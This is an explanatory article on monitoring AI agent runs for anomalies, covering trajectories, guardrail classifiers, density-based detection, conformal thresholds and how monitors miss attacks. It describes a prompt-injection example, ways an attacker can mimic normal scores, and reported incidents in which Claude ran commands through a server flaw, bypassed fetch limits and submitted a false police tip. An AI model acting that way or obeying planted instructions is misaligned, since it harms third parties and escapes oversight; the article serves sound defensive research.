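# Detecting abnormal behaviour in AI agents, and how detection depends on what counts as normal

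## Agent runs and the monitors that read them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. A tool is any program that the model can start, such as a web search, a file reader, an email client or a database query. The model writes the tool's name and arguments, the surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next step. Anomaly detection for agents is the attempt to automatically find runs that have gone wrong. Programs called monitors do this by reading the record of an agent's actions and returning a verdict or a number. What a monitor counts as wrong depends on what it counts as normal, and the definition of normal comes from written instructions, examples that people have labelled, or a collection of past runs.

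### One run, step by step

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, a documentation page for developers who use its Claude models, describes a single tool call. Claude decides when to fetch a page based on the prompt and the available web addresses, the interface retrieves the full text, and Claude analyses it and responds. An agent run repeats this cycle, usually with several different tools. *TraceAegis* (2025), a paper on anomaly detection for agents, formally defines an agent as a policy, a rule that maps the history of interactions so far to the next action, which is either a tool call or a special "finish" action.

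Suppose an office worker asks an agent, "Check the March invoice from Harlow Print against our purchase order and email me any difference." The run might go like this.

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search_mail | "Harlow Print invoice March" | one message with an attachment, invoice_0317.pdf |
| 2 | read_file | invoice_0317.pdf | total £1,240, order number 5581 |
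| 3 | query_orders | order number 5581 | total £1,180 |
| 4 | send_email | to the worker: "The invoice is £60 higher than the order." | sent |

The ordered record of a run is its trajectory, written τ:

τ = (q, c₁, c₂, …, cₙ), where cₜ = (fₜ, xₜ, oₜ)

Here q is the user's request and cₜ is the tool call at step t, made up of the tool's name fₜ, its arguments xₜ and the observation oₜ it returns. In the invoice run, n is 4 and f₃ is query_orders. *Trajectory Guard* (2026), which presents a small detector for agent runs, similarly writes a run as a sequence of steps intended to fulfil a user's task. The request comes first because the same calls can be right under one request and wrong under another. If the worker had asked the agent to draft a note and wait for approval, step 4 would be a fault.

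Real records also hold other kinds of information. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list retrieved documents, reads and writes to the agent's memory, permissions, errors, messages between agents and the model's stated reasons for its choices. They advise caution about those reasons, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored memory it never mentions. Its stated reasoning is therefore another output, not a direct view of the computation behind the action. A monitor can be no more reliable than the log it reads, and the survey found no reports that the logging systems it reviewed sign their records or make tampering evident.

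### What goes wrong

The simplest failure is a mistake, such as opening the April invoice at step 2. The email will then be false even if the agent makes every later call correctly.

An agent can also get stuck repeating a search that finds nothing, even though each call is harmless by itself. *TrajAD* (2026), a paper that defines anomaly detection on trajectories as a task, criticises earlier safeguards mainly for failing to catch this kind of problem. They check the final answer against facts or filter tool calls one at a time, so they miss infinite loops and redundant actions, which show up only in the sequence of steps.

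Overreach is when an agent does more than the user allowed, such as paying the invoice or demanding a refund from the supplier. AI companies test for it directly. The evaluations in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* include cases where an agent bypasses an explicit denial, attacks infrastructure outside its authorised task, takes a destructive action or exceeds its permissions.

In a prompt injection attack, an adversary plants instructions in material that the agent will read, in order to redirect it. The invoice might contain a line in white type that tells the agent to forward all supplier invoices to an outside address. The attack can work because observations enter the same stream of text as the user's request, so the model may treat the planted line as a command. *TraceAegis* lists tool responses, including ones an attacker has crafted, as a source of anomalies alongside the user's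 prompt. Developers can reduce the risk. Claude's web fetch tool, for example, accepts only URLs that the user supplied or that earlier searches and fetches returned. Anthropic still warns of a residual risk and, where data leaks are a concern, suggests restricting fetches to permitted domains or disabling them.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed four groups of incidents, none of which involved an attacker, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its fetch tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and described most of the behaviour as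 "persistence", meaning that Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes the server case, in which a run moved gradually from ordinary work to an intrusion. The model Claude Mythos Preview met an error in a university's public analysis tool and looked for the cause, which is ordinary work for an agent. It found a script on the server that returned any file on request, and used it to read the script's own code. The code had a flaw that let outsiders execute commands, and the model executed some to finish its calculations. That last step was clearly an intrusion, but it is hard to name the exact step at which the search became one.

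The case that reached the newspapers involved a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2026) reports that on 18 July the model filled in a police form about an unsolved homicide and indicated that it might have information. Search Engine Journal adds that the tip mentioned a person "matching the description" although the page described no suspect. The site's records marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and the police department called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

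The problem with this run was what the submitted text meant and who would receive it. A monitor checking the run against its instructions would have found no breach, because they barred steps such as logging in or sharing personal information but did not forbid submitting forms. Comparing it with earlier runs of the same evaluation might also have missed the problem, if those runs also filled in forms on whatever page came up. In Anthropic's reading of the transcript, Claude seemed to be making up example content, with no attempt to deceive.

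### Three families of monitor

An action-level classifier judges one tool call. It takes in the tool's name and arguments, often with the request and the preceding steps, and outputs either a decision to allow or block the call or a probability that the call is harmful. It fits most naturally before the call runs, when fₜ and xₜ exist but oₜ does not. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a classifier that looks for attempts by a model to probe aggressively or escape a testing environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. An action-level classifier can also run after a call, for instance to search the returned text for planted instructions.

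A trajectory detector takes the request and the run so far, or the whole run if it has finished, and outputs a verdict or a score. Some detectors also identify the step where the problem began. During a run, a detector can limit the damage. In *TrajAD*, an anomaly at step t halts the agent before step t+1, and the agent can return to the faulty step without restarting the entire task. After a run, a detector can help investigators find out what happened, but it is too late to undo actions such as sending an email. Anthropic, for example, ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations to look for escapes from the sandbox, the walled-off environment in which its models work during tests. In evaluations that used the company's sandbox tooling, the monitors found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources, but they did find configuration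 errors that models had used.

Developers build a normality model by fitting it to a sample of past runs, called the baseline. The model then scores how badly a new run fits. The baseline represents a reference distribution, which is the probability distribution over trajectories that the monitor treats as normal. The model can score each call as it arrives, given the calls before it, or score the finished run. Because it needs no examples of failure, it can in principle catch a failure that nobody has thought of. But the score measures only how unusual a run is, so somebody still has to check whether an unusual run was bad.

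The families overlap. A normality model that scores whole runs does the same job as a trajectory detector, but it learns from a sample of ordinary runs, while other detectors learn from labelled failures or apply written rules. Many systems also combine early and late checks. Wang and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the stakes. In their view, a low-risk system that answers questions from documents may only need its claims checked afterwards, while an agent with powerful tools may need every parameter recorded as it runs.

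### Scores, thresholds and counts

Most detectors give each run an anomaly score s(τ), which is higher for runs that look worse, and raise an alert when the score reaches a threshold. Researchers measure a detector by applying it to runs they already know to be good or bad and counting the results. For example, a hypothetical test might have 1,000 runs, 50 of them bad.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
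|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good runs | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of all runs that are bad, is 50/1,000, or 5%. Recall, the share of bad runs that the detector flags, is 40/50, or 80%. The false-positive rate, the share of good runs that it flags, is 38/950, or 4%. Precision, the share of flagged runs that are bad, is 40/78, or about 51%. So even with a false-positive rate of only 4%, reviewers get nearly one false alarm for every true one, and the proportion of false alarms rises as bad runs become rarer. Accuracy is a poor measure of this problem, since a detector that never raised an alert would classify 95% of these runs correctly.

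F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here F1 is about 0.63. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low when either is low, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

All these figures except the base rate depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more bad runs but also flags more good ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random bad run above a random good one, with ties counted as half. If two good runs score 0.1 and 0.4 and two bad runs score 0.3 and 0.9, the bad run scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC is useful for ranking detectors, but an operator can't use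 it to choose a threshold, and it includes performance at false-positive rates that no operator would accept.

### From user profiles to agent profiles

Detecting trouble as a departure from habit is much older than language models. In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, based on the hypothesis that anyone who exploits a weakness in a computer system will use the system abnormally. Her model keeps historical profiles of how users normally behave towards the system's programs and files. It matches each new log entry with the appropriate profile, updates the profile where necessary and reports anomalies. One of its tests computes the mean and standard deviation of past values of a measurement, such as the number of logins in a day, and flags a new value more than a chosen number of standard deviations from the mean. Another tabulates how often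 one type of event follows another and flags improbable transitions. The model doesn't need a description of the attack, unlike misuse detection, which searches logs for the signatures of known attacks and can miss a new one.

Company security departments later extended such profiles from users to devices and software accounts. *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive of the security vendor Exabeam, describes user profiles as covering the systems a person opens, login patterns, data use and administrative actions. Significant deviations can trigger an investigation. The method suits people because most employees work predictable hours, from familiar places, with a consistent set of applications.

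Agents have fewer such habits. The Exabeam executive, whose employer has a commercial interest here, says an agent may legitimately work at 3 am and contact dozens of services within seconds, so the signs that reveal a stolen employee account mean little. Agents also choose their own way to a goal. The invoice agent could have opened the order database first, or looked for the invoice in shared folders instead of the mail. The same request may produce a different route on another day, since language models usually pick their words with some randomness. A baseline of a few dozen runs will not contain every good route, so a route missing from it may still be sound. Harmful runs can also resemble normal ones. An agent that obeys the white line in the invoice and forwards the supplier's bills to a stranger needs only search_mail, read_file and send_email, all of which the legitimate run also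 used.

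## How the choice of normal runs enters the definition of an anomaly

The usual definition of an anomaly rests on probability. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) starts from the idea that an anomaly deviates considerably from some concept of normality, takes that concept to be a probability distribution, and counts as anomalous whatever falls in a region of low probability. For agent runs, let Q be the reference distribution and Q(τ) the probability it gives to the run τ. The rule is then:

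flag τ if Q(τ) ≤ ρ

where ρ is a threshold on probability. The matching anomaly score is s(τ) = −log Q(τ), which grows as a run becomes less probable. A model fitted to the baseline only estimates Q, but the definition has difficulties that would remain even if the operator knew Q exactly.

### One export, several verdicts

Suppose a company's customer-support agents export a whole database table in 1 in 10,000 runs, while its data-team agents do so in 1 in 5. A monitor raises an alert when a run contains an event that occurs in less than 1% of baseline runs. Whether it flags an export depends on which agents' runs are in the baseline.

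| Baseline | Share of runs with an export | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Support only | 0.01% | alert |
| Data team only | 20% | no alert |
| 90% support, 10% data team | about 2% | no alert |
| 99% support, 1% data team | about 0.2% | alert |

The rate in the 90/10 mix is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02009. The alert stops once data-team runs make up about 5% of the baseline. If the data team grew from 3% to 6% of the company's runs, the alert would stop for everyone, including support agents whose behaviour had not changed.

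Pooling also hides an export by a hijacked support agent, which is the case a security team would most like to find. Among 10,000 pooled runs, the 1,000 from the data team contain about 200 exports and the 9,000 from support contain about one. If an attacker makes a support agent export a table, that run is grouped with about 200 routine exports. A separate baseline for each team would expose it, but each baseline would contain fewer runs. A sample of 500 support runs would contain no exports about 95% of the time, and a monitor fitted to such a sample could not distinguish an event that happens once in 10,000 runs from one that happens once in a million.

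The support baseline measures how unusual an export is for a support agent, and the pooled baseline measures how unusual it is for the company's agents in general. Both are statistically valid, so someone has to decide which comparison matters.

### The background measure

In the rule above, two events with the same probability always get the same score. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, used a more general form that removes this restriction. They measure the concentration of Q relative to a second distribution µ, the background measure. For runs with discrete probabilities, the relative density is

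h(τ) = Q(τ) / µ(τ)

and a run is anomalous if h(τ) ≤ ρ. If µ gives every possible run the same weight, h is proportional to Q(τ) and the simple rule returns. Steinwart and colleagues stress that, once the data distribution is fixed, µ and ρ together define the anomalies. Many popular methods, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates, rest on an unstated uniform µ, which leaves the user only ρ to choose.

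Two equally rare events can have different values of h, depending on µ. Suppose a table export and a customer writing in Welsh each occur in 1 of 10,000 support runs. If µ is uniform, both have the same h. Now suppose µ is the security team's guess at how often each event occurs in hijacked runs, 1 in 4 for the export and 1 in 10,000 for Welsh. Then h is 0.0001/0.25 = 0.0004 for the export and 0.0001/0.0001 = 1 for Welsh. Any threshold between these values flags the export but not the Welsh conversation.

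Steinwart and colleagues also proved that finding low values of h is the same problem as telling two kinds of sample apart. Label runs drawn from Q as normal and artificial runs drawn from µ as abnormal, and mix them so that a share w = 1/(1 + ρ) is normal. The probability that a run in this mixture is normal is

P(normal | τ) = w·h(τ) / (w·h(τ) + 1 − w)

which exceeds one half exactly when h(τ) > ρ. A perfect classifier for the mixture is therefore a perfect anomaly detector for that µ and ρ. The result justifies an old trick, training a classifier on real data against made-up anomalies, provided that the developer chooses the made-up anomalies well. It also means that whoever writes the generator of fake failures has chosen µ, whether or not they think of it that way.

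### Long runs and short runs

A model of agent runs usually assigns a probability to each tool call, given the request and the earlier calls, and multiplies these probabilities to get the likelihood of the run. Each probability is below one, so every additional call lowers the likelihood, and long runs look improbable even if nothing unusual happens in them.

A run of ten ordinary steps, each with probability 0.5, has likelihood 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. A run of three steps with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01 has likelihood 0.0025, so raw likelihood ranks the ordinary run as stranger. Averaging the log-probability per step reverses the order, and so does dividing each run's likelihood by its likelihood under a background measure that gives every step probability 0.1. The table adds a third run, an agent stuck in a loop, whose next step is easy to predict.

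| Run | Likelihood | Mean log-probability per step | Likelihood ÷ background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 0.5 | 0.001 | −0.69 | 9.8 million |
| Three steps at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01 | 0.0025 | −2.00 | 2.5 |
| Ten steps at 0.95 (a loop) | 0.60 | −0.05 | 6.0 billion |

All three scores rank the loop as the most normal run in the set, so a one-sided rule, which flags only improbable runs, will never catch it.

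A two-sided rule can catch both the rare step and the loop. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed one for image models in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. Their test compares the average of −log p with the model's entropy, which the average should approach for data drawn from the model itself, and rejects inputs that are too far from it in either direction. It rejects in both directions because the most probable single outcome may be nothing like an ordinary one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of a thousand tosses is all heads, but that sequence will almost certainly never occur. When the test is applied per step to the runs in the table, with 0.69 as the ordinary value, the gap is 1.31 for the run with the rare step and 0.64 for the loop, so a tolerance of 0.5 catches both.

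Averaging dilutes a single bad step. If 99 steps in a run of 100 have probability 0.5 and one has probability 0.01, the mean log probability is −0.73, hardly different from the −0.69 of a run with every step at 0.5. *Trajectory Guard* makes a similar criticism of detectors that average the numerical representations of a plan's steps. Scoring a run by its least probable step avoids dilution but again penalises long runs. If 1 ordinary step in 100 is as improbable as 0.01, a sound run of 100 steps has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Choosing how to summarise a run therefore involves judging whether trouble will come as one strange step or as a general drift.

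### Seconds per call and calls per second

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raised a more basic objection about quantities on a continuous scale, such as times and amounts. A model gives these a density, meaning probability per unit of the scale, so the density changes when the scale changes.

Suppose the time x that a tool call takes has density e⁻ˣ, with x in seconds. A call of 0.1 seconds then has density 0.90 and a call of 2 seconds has density 0.14, so the slow call looks stranger. Now record the same calls by speed, y = 1/x calls per second. The change-of-variables formula divides the old density by the amount of local stretching:

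p(y) = p(x) / |dy/dx| = x²·e⁻ˣ

The fast call now has density 0.009 and the slow one 0.54, so the fast call looks stranger. The two logs contain the same information, and the densities are correct in both.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that an anomaly is a property of the underlying event, so with unlimited data a sound method should give the same result under any continuous, reversible re-encoding of the data. Density methods fail this requirement. Under mild conditions, one can choose any ranking of the points and find a re-encoding whose density produces it; the proof stretches only one coordinate. In two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. One can also re-encode the data so that every point has density 1, in which case neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can tell the points apart.

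An agent's log consists mostly of names and text, and reversible relabelling does not change the probability of a discrete item. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction therefore does not carry over directly, but they note that the choice of categories, including how software splits text into units, introduces a similar freedom. In the invoice attack from the white-text example, if the log records only tool names, the hijacked run contains an ordinary send_email call. If the log also records the recipient's domain, the run contains a message to a domain that no earlier run had contacted. If it records the full text of each message, every run is unique and nearly all are about equally improbable. The design of the log therefore determines part of what will count as an anomaly before anyone fits a model.

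The ratio h = Q/µ stays the same under a reversible change of scale, because the stretching factor cancels between numerator and denominator. Le Lan and Dinh therefore consider such ratios more promising, though using them requires an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. However, no choice of µ can recover details that the log omits, such as recipients.

### The likelihood paradox in image models

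A practical failure with images prompted much of this theory. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a neural network that computes an exact density for any image, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on pictures of house numbers from the SVHN collection. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, a measure on which lower numbers mean likelier images, and the house numbers averaged 2.389. The model thus assigned much higher likelihood to the house numbers than to new photographs from the collection it was trained on. Two other kinds of model behaved in the same way. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

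Researchers have argued about the cause ever since. Some attribute it to features that have little to do with the subject of the data. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a similar failure with bacterial DNA. Their model's likelihoods depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, a general statistic that does little to identify the bacterium. They trained a second model on randomly mutated sequences, which kept the general statistics but lost the finer patterns, and scored each sequence by the ratio of the two models' likelihoods. AUROC for detecting unfamiliar bacteria rose from 0.626 to 0.755. In Steinwart and colleagues' terms, they had replaced a uniform µ with a better one. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) traced the image failure to complexity,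 since simple images get high likelihoods whatever they show, and its correction also amounts to a likelihood ratio.

Researchers also disagree about whether the models are at fault when likelihood tests fail. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) think they are. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from a collection of animals and vehicles, even with infinite samples, so a correct model should give house numbers zero density, and a threshold on density would then work perfectly. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) more cautiously holds that the failures are not by themselves unequivocal evidence of a badly calibrated model. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the two distributions have zero overlap, because the slightest random noise in the pixels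 would make every image possible under both.

Zhang and colleagues' premise that normal and abnormal data do not overlap looks weak for agents. An agent may forward an invoice to an outside address because it is following a hidden instruction or because the company's accountant works there, and a log without the relevant context could be identical in both cases. Zhang and colleagues prove that when good and bad runs overlap like this, no test can be free of error, and a wrong model of normal data may detect anomalies better than a perfect one.

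Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give a simple example of this. Suppose normal data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign data follow one centred on 2. A correct model of the normal data rates −2 and 2 as equally strange, although 2 is far more likely to be foreign. A badly wrong model centred far to the left rates values as stranger the further right they lie, which is the best possible ranking here. Li and colleagues also found that detection in real image features improved steadily as they made the density model worse. They explain this with Bayes' rule. The chance that x is foreign depends on the ratio p(x | foreign)/p(x), which p(x) alone does not determine.

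The paradox is still unresolved. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found that many kinds of network assign higher density to simpler images, even after training on a single complicated one. After that single-image training, one model's ranking of unseen images had a correlation of about 0.95 with its ranking after full training, though another model's correlation fell to 0.13. They also tested the 2018 paper's explanation that house numbers score well because their pixels vary less. Adding a little noise to the house numbers barely changed their variance, which remained below that of the photographs (0.0503 against 0.0626), but it pushed their likelihood below that of the photographs. Correcting for complexity also left the preference for simple images largely in place. In text, Lu and colleagues connect the same tendency to repetitive strings with little meaning,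 so a monitor that flags low-likelihood runs may miss looping agents.

In a recent fix, *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim (2026) distorts each input more strongly the less it resembles a stored bank of normal examples, which restores the expected order. The order persists even if the model receives only noise in place of the image, so the comparison with stored examples seems to account for most of the effect. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises earlier fixes for reducing the evidence to one or a few numbers. It instead keeps the responses from every node of its model and uses them to judge inputs in batches.

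### Frequent, correct, and suited to the task

So far "normal" has meant frequent under Q, but in ordinary speech it also implies approval. *Folk Judgments of Normality* reports three experiments on the idea that people's sense of what is normal combines the average and the ideal. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality*, describe the concept as partly descriptive and partly prescriptive. People who build monitors need to distinguish frequency from approval, and both from a third sense that matters for agents in particular.

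A run can be called normal because it is frequent, correct or suited to its task. A run is frequent if agents often behave that way. It is correct if it meets some standard, such as a written procedure or an expert's example. *TrajAD* uses this second sense, with gold-standard solutions as its normal runs and deliberately altered versions of them as its anomalies. A run is suited to its task if its steps serve the request that started it. In probability terms, this third sense replaces Q(τ), the probability of the run, with Q(c₁, …, cₙ | q), the probability of the tool calls given the request q. *Trajectory Guard* treats a wrong plan for the task and a malformed plan as separate faults.

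A run can easily be normal in one sense and abnormal in another. Suppose most invoice agents report the total on the invoice without comparing it to the purchase order. Skipping the check is then frequent but incorrect, and a monitor based on frequency would flag the rare agent that correctly does the full comparison. If the user had asked only for the invoice's due date, the same comparison would not suit the request, even if the agent did it flawlessly. The monitor would raise no alert if comparisons were common overall, unless its model took the request into account.

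Harm is a further question again, and frequency does not settle it.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | An agent compares an invoice with its order. No alert, rightly. | Agents copy card numbers into a shared log on every run. No alert: a miss. |
| **Rare** | A customer writes in Welsh. Alert: a false alarm. | A hijacked support agent exports a table. Alert, rightly. |

A normality model can separate the rows of this table but has no information about the columns. More baseline runs from the same source will give it a more accurate estimate of how common the card-number leak is, but will also make the leak look more normal. The approach therefore assumes that most harmful runs are rare, and that enough rare runs are harmful to justify flagging them. An attacker can undermine the first assumption by imitating common runs, and a busy service with varied customers may violate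 the second every day.

The same behaviour can also change rows when the log or the baseline changes. The hijacked invoice agent belongs in the frequent row if the monitor reads only tool names, and in the rare row if it also reads recipients. The table export changes rows when the data team's runs are added to the baseline. To separate the columns, a monitor needs information about harm from another source, such as labelled failures, written rules, a reviewer's judgement or a background measure that describes likely attacks.

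### What conformal p-values guarantee

A raw anomaly score has no natural threshold. Conformal methods provide one, together with a proof about false alarms, and they work with any score function. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe the standard procedure. The developer splits the baseline in two, fits the normality model to one part, and uses it to score the n runs in the other, the calibration set. A new run τ then gets the p-value

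p = (1 + number of calibration runs that score at least s(τ)) / (n + 1)

If 7 of 999 calibration runs score at least as high as a new run, the new run's p-value is (7 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.008. A monitor that flags p-values of at most α = 0.01 would raise an alert. If a new run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs, the probability of an alert is at most α.

The proof assumes only that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. The new run's score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it lands in the top 1% at most 1% of the time. This bound holds regardless of the quality of the score or the shape of Q. However, a small calibration set can make alerts impossible, because the smallest possible p-value with n calibration runs is 1/(n + 1). With 50 runs that is about 0.02,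 so a monitor with α = 0.01 would never raise an alert.

Bates and colleagues point out that the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, but the developer has only one. With 99 calibration runs and α = 0.01, the monitor flags anything stranger than the strangest calibration run. If the calibration set happens to contain no very strange runs, the threshold will be too low for as long as the monitor uses it. The true false-positive rate exceeds 2%, twice α, in about 13.5% of calibration sets of this size (0.98⁹⁹). Bates and colleagues constructed stricter p-values that hold for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, but using them sometimes means detecting fewer outliers.

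Exchangeability fails when the new runs come from a different source. If a monitor calibrated on support runs scores exports as extremely strange, it will flag about 20% of the data team's sound runs, regardless of α. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a time-varying threshold on successful robot runs, so that at most a share α of new successful runs should trigger an alarm. It faces a milder version of the problem, because exchangeability holds only approximately for tasks absent from the calibration set. Successful runs scored similarly on seen and unseen tasks, which is encouraging evidence that the threshold transfers, but this was observed only on the tasks tested, and the proof does not guarantee it. Tests of agent monitors under larger shifts have given less encouraging results.

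The guarantee also covers only runs from the reference distribution, so it sets no minimum for recall. A monitor that ignores the run and draws its score at random has valid conformal p-values, but at α = 0.01 its false-positive rate and its recall are both 1%. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), which applies conformal anomaly detection to language-model agents, notes that the method's efficacy depends on the underlying score. Zhang and colleagues proved that essentially any test based on a summary of one input, such as a score, does no better than chance against some foreign distributions, even if the tester knows the normal distribution exactly. Such a distribution can be constructed by keeping the distribution of the score the same and changing everything the score leaves out, as an attacker does by changing an email's recipient while reproducing ordinary scores.

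Operators who check thousands of runs may care less about the false-positive rate than about how many alerts are worth reading. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this as control of the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged items that came from the reference distribution. The usual tool is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th is at most kα/m, and flags the first k runs. Conformal p-values are not independent, since all of them use the same calibration runs, but Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still works on average. The dependence does make some other methods unreliable. Fisher's test, which combines many p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers, should give a false alarm 5% of the time at the usual setting, but it gives one 20.5%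 of the time when there are three times as many new runs as calibration runs. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) extends the theory with upper bounds on the share of false discoveries that hold for every threshold at once, so an operator can pick the threshold after seeing the results.

A false discovery in this sense is a flagged run that came from the reference distribution, whether or not it did harm. If a support agent starts to serve a new country, its runs there come from a different distribution, so every alert about them counts as a true discovery. An operator could therefore hold the false discovery rate at 10% and still find that none of the flagged runs did anything wrong.

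## Classifiers that judge one action at a time

Conformal methods need a sample of past runs, which a newly deployed agent may not have. A developer can still use an action-level classifier, often called a guardrail or guard, to check each tool call against a written policy, the user's request or labelled examples before the call runs.

### From a proposed call to a verdict

Suppose the invoice agent has read the hidden line in white type and now proposes a send_email call that would forward the supplier's invoices to an outside address. The surrounding software holds the call and passes it to the classifier, which in general computes

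G(q, hₜ, fₜ, xₜ, d) → verdict

Here hₜ is the history of steps before step t, d is the tool's description, and q, fₜ and xₜ are the request, tool name and arguments, as before. The arguments contain the outside address. The request shows that the worker wanted an email sent to themselves, and the history shows that the outside address first appeared inside the invoice. Many classifiers receive only some of these inputs.

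If a classifier estimates the probability p that the call is harmful, the right cutoff for p depends on costs. If a needless block costs B and a harmful call costs L, blocking is cheaper on average when

p > B / (B + L)

The cutoff is 1% if a leak is 99 times as bad as an interruption, and 50% if the two are equally bad. The cutoff should therefore be lower for irreversible calls than for calls the agent can easily undo.

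*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives each call one of four verdicts. Calls marked "allow" or "warn" run, those marked "block" do not, and those marked "review" go to a person or a second policy. Because a warning doesn't stop the call, Yang counts it as a miss when the correct verdict was "block".

Stopping a call also doesn't determine what the agent does next. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested existing guards on prompt injections and found an average recall of 58.57%. Even when the guards detected the risk, they stopped fewer than 37.26% of attacks, and the agent rarely finished the user's legitimate task. Sun and colleagues trained a guard with a third option, "update", which tells the agent what is wrong and asks for a new plan. Across their tests, the attack success rate fell from 74.45% to 10.42%, and the task completion rate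 rose from 28.45% to 68.60%.

### Rules with risk levels

AgentTrust is mainly a set of written rules. It rewrites a command to undo simple disguises, such as a variable that hides the name of the deletion command, then compares each version with 42 risk patterns and 170 rules. Every rule has a risk level, from none to critical, and a verdict. AgentTrust applies the strictest matching verdict, and a call that matches nothing runs by default. For example, it allows an agent to delete a project's folder of downloaded packages but not the whole disk.

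Yang compared the rules with both simpler alternatives and more expensive ones on 300 scenarios. In these results, a false positive is any verdict other than "allow" on a safe action, and a miss is an "allow" or "warn" on an action the classifier should have blocked.

| Method | Correct verdicts | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of 50 forbidden patterns | 49.3% | 0.0% | 88.4% |
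| AgentTrust rules | 95.0% | 2.3% | 5.4% |
| Language model (DeepSeek-V3) with a short prompt | 82.3% | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| Rules, with the model as second opinion | 88.0% | 9.0% | 0.8% |

The combined system runs the model on every action the rules don't block and uses the stricter of the two verdicts. It catches more but also interrupts more often, and its accuracy falls because the extra interruptions outnumber the extra catches. Which version is better depends on L and B, so the accuracy column is a poor basis for choosing.

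Yang also wrote the rules, the scenarios and the labels. On the current scenarios, an early version with 22 rules gave 44.3% correct verdicts, and the next version, with 68 rules, gave 94.0%. A second set of 630 scenarios was meant to be more independent, but when it exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. On this second set, the rules missed 6.4% of dangerous actions, or 15.7% without the step that undoes disguises. Yang says that this is not a test on unseen cases. The figures mostly measure how completely the rules express Yang's policy, and a company with a different policy would get different error rates from the same software.

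### Does the action serve the request?

A rule against outside email would stop the hijacked invoice agent, but it would also stop an agent whose user wanted it to email an accountant. AlignmentCheck, an experimental part of Meta's guardrail system *LlamaFirewall* (2025), instead prompts a language model to compare the agent's actions with the user's stated goal. It is partly a trajectory detector because it reads the whole record so far, but it can intervene while the agent is still working. On Meta's own test of goal hijacking, it detected over 80% of hijackings with a false-positive rate below 4%, using Llama models with no extra training for the task. Meta also tested it on AgentDojo, a public prompt-injection benchmark.

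If a request is harmful, an action that serves it should be blocked even when it does exactly what was asked. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*. A skill here is a reusable written procedure, such as how to edit and publish an image. The skills contained nothing malicious, but they made agents better at carrying out harmful requests as well as good ones. One agent refused a request to microwave a phone when it had no skills, but complied when it had them.

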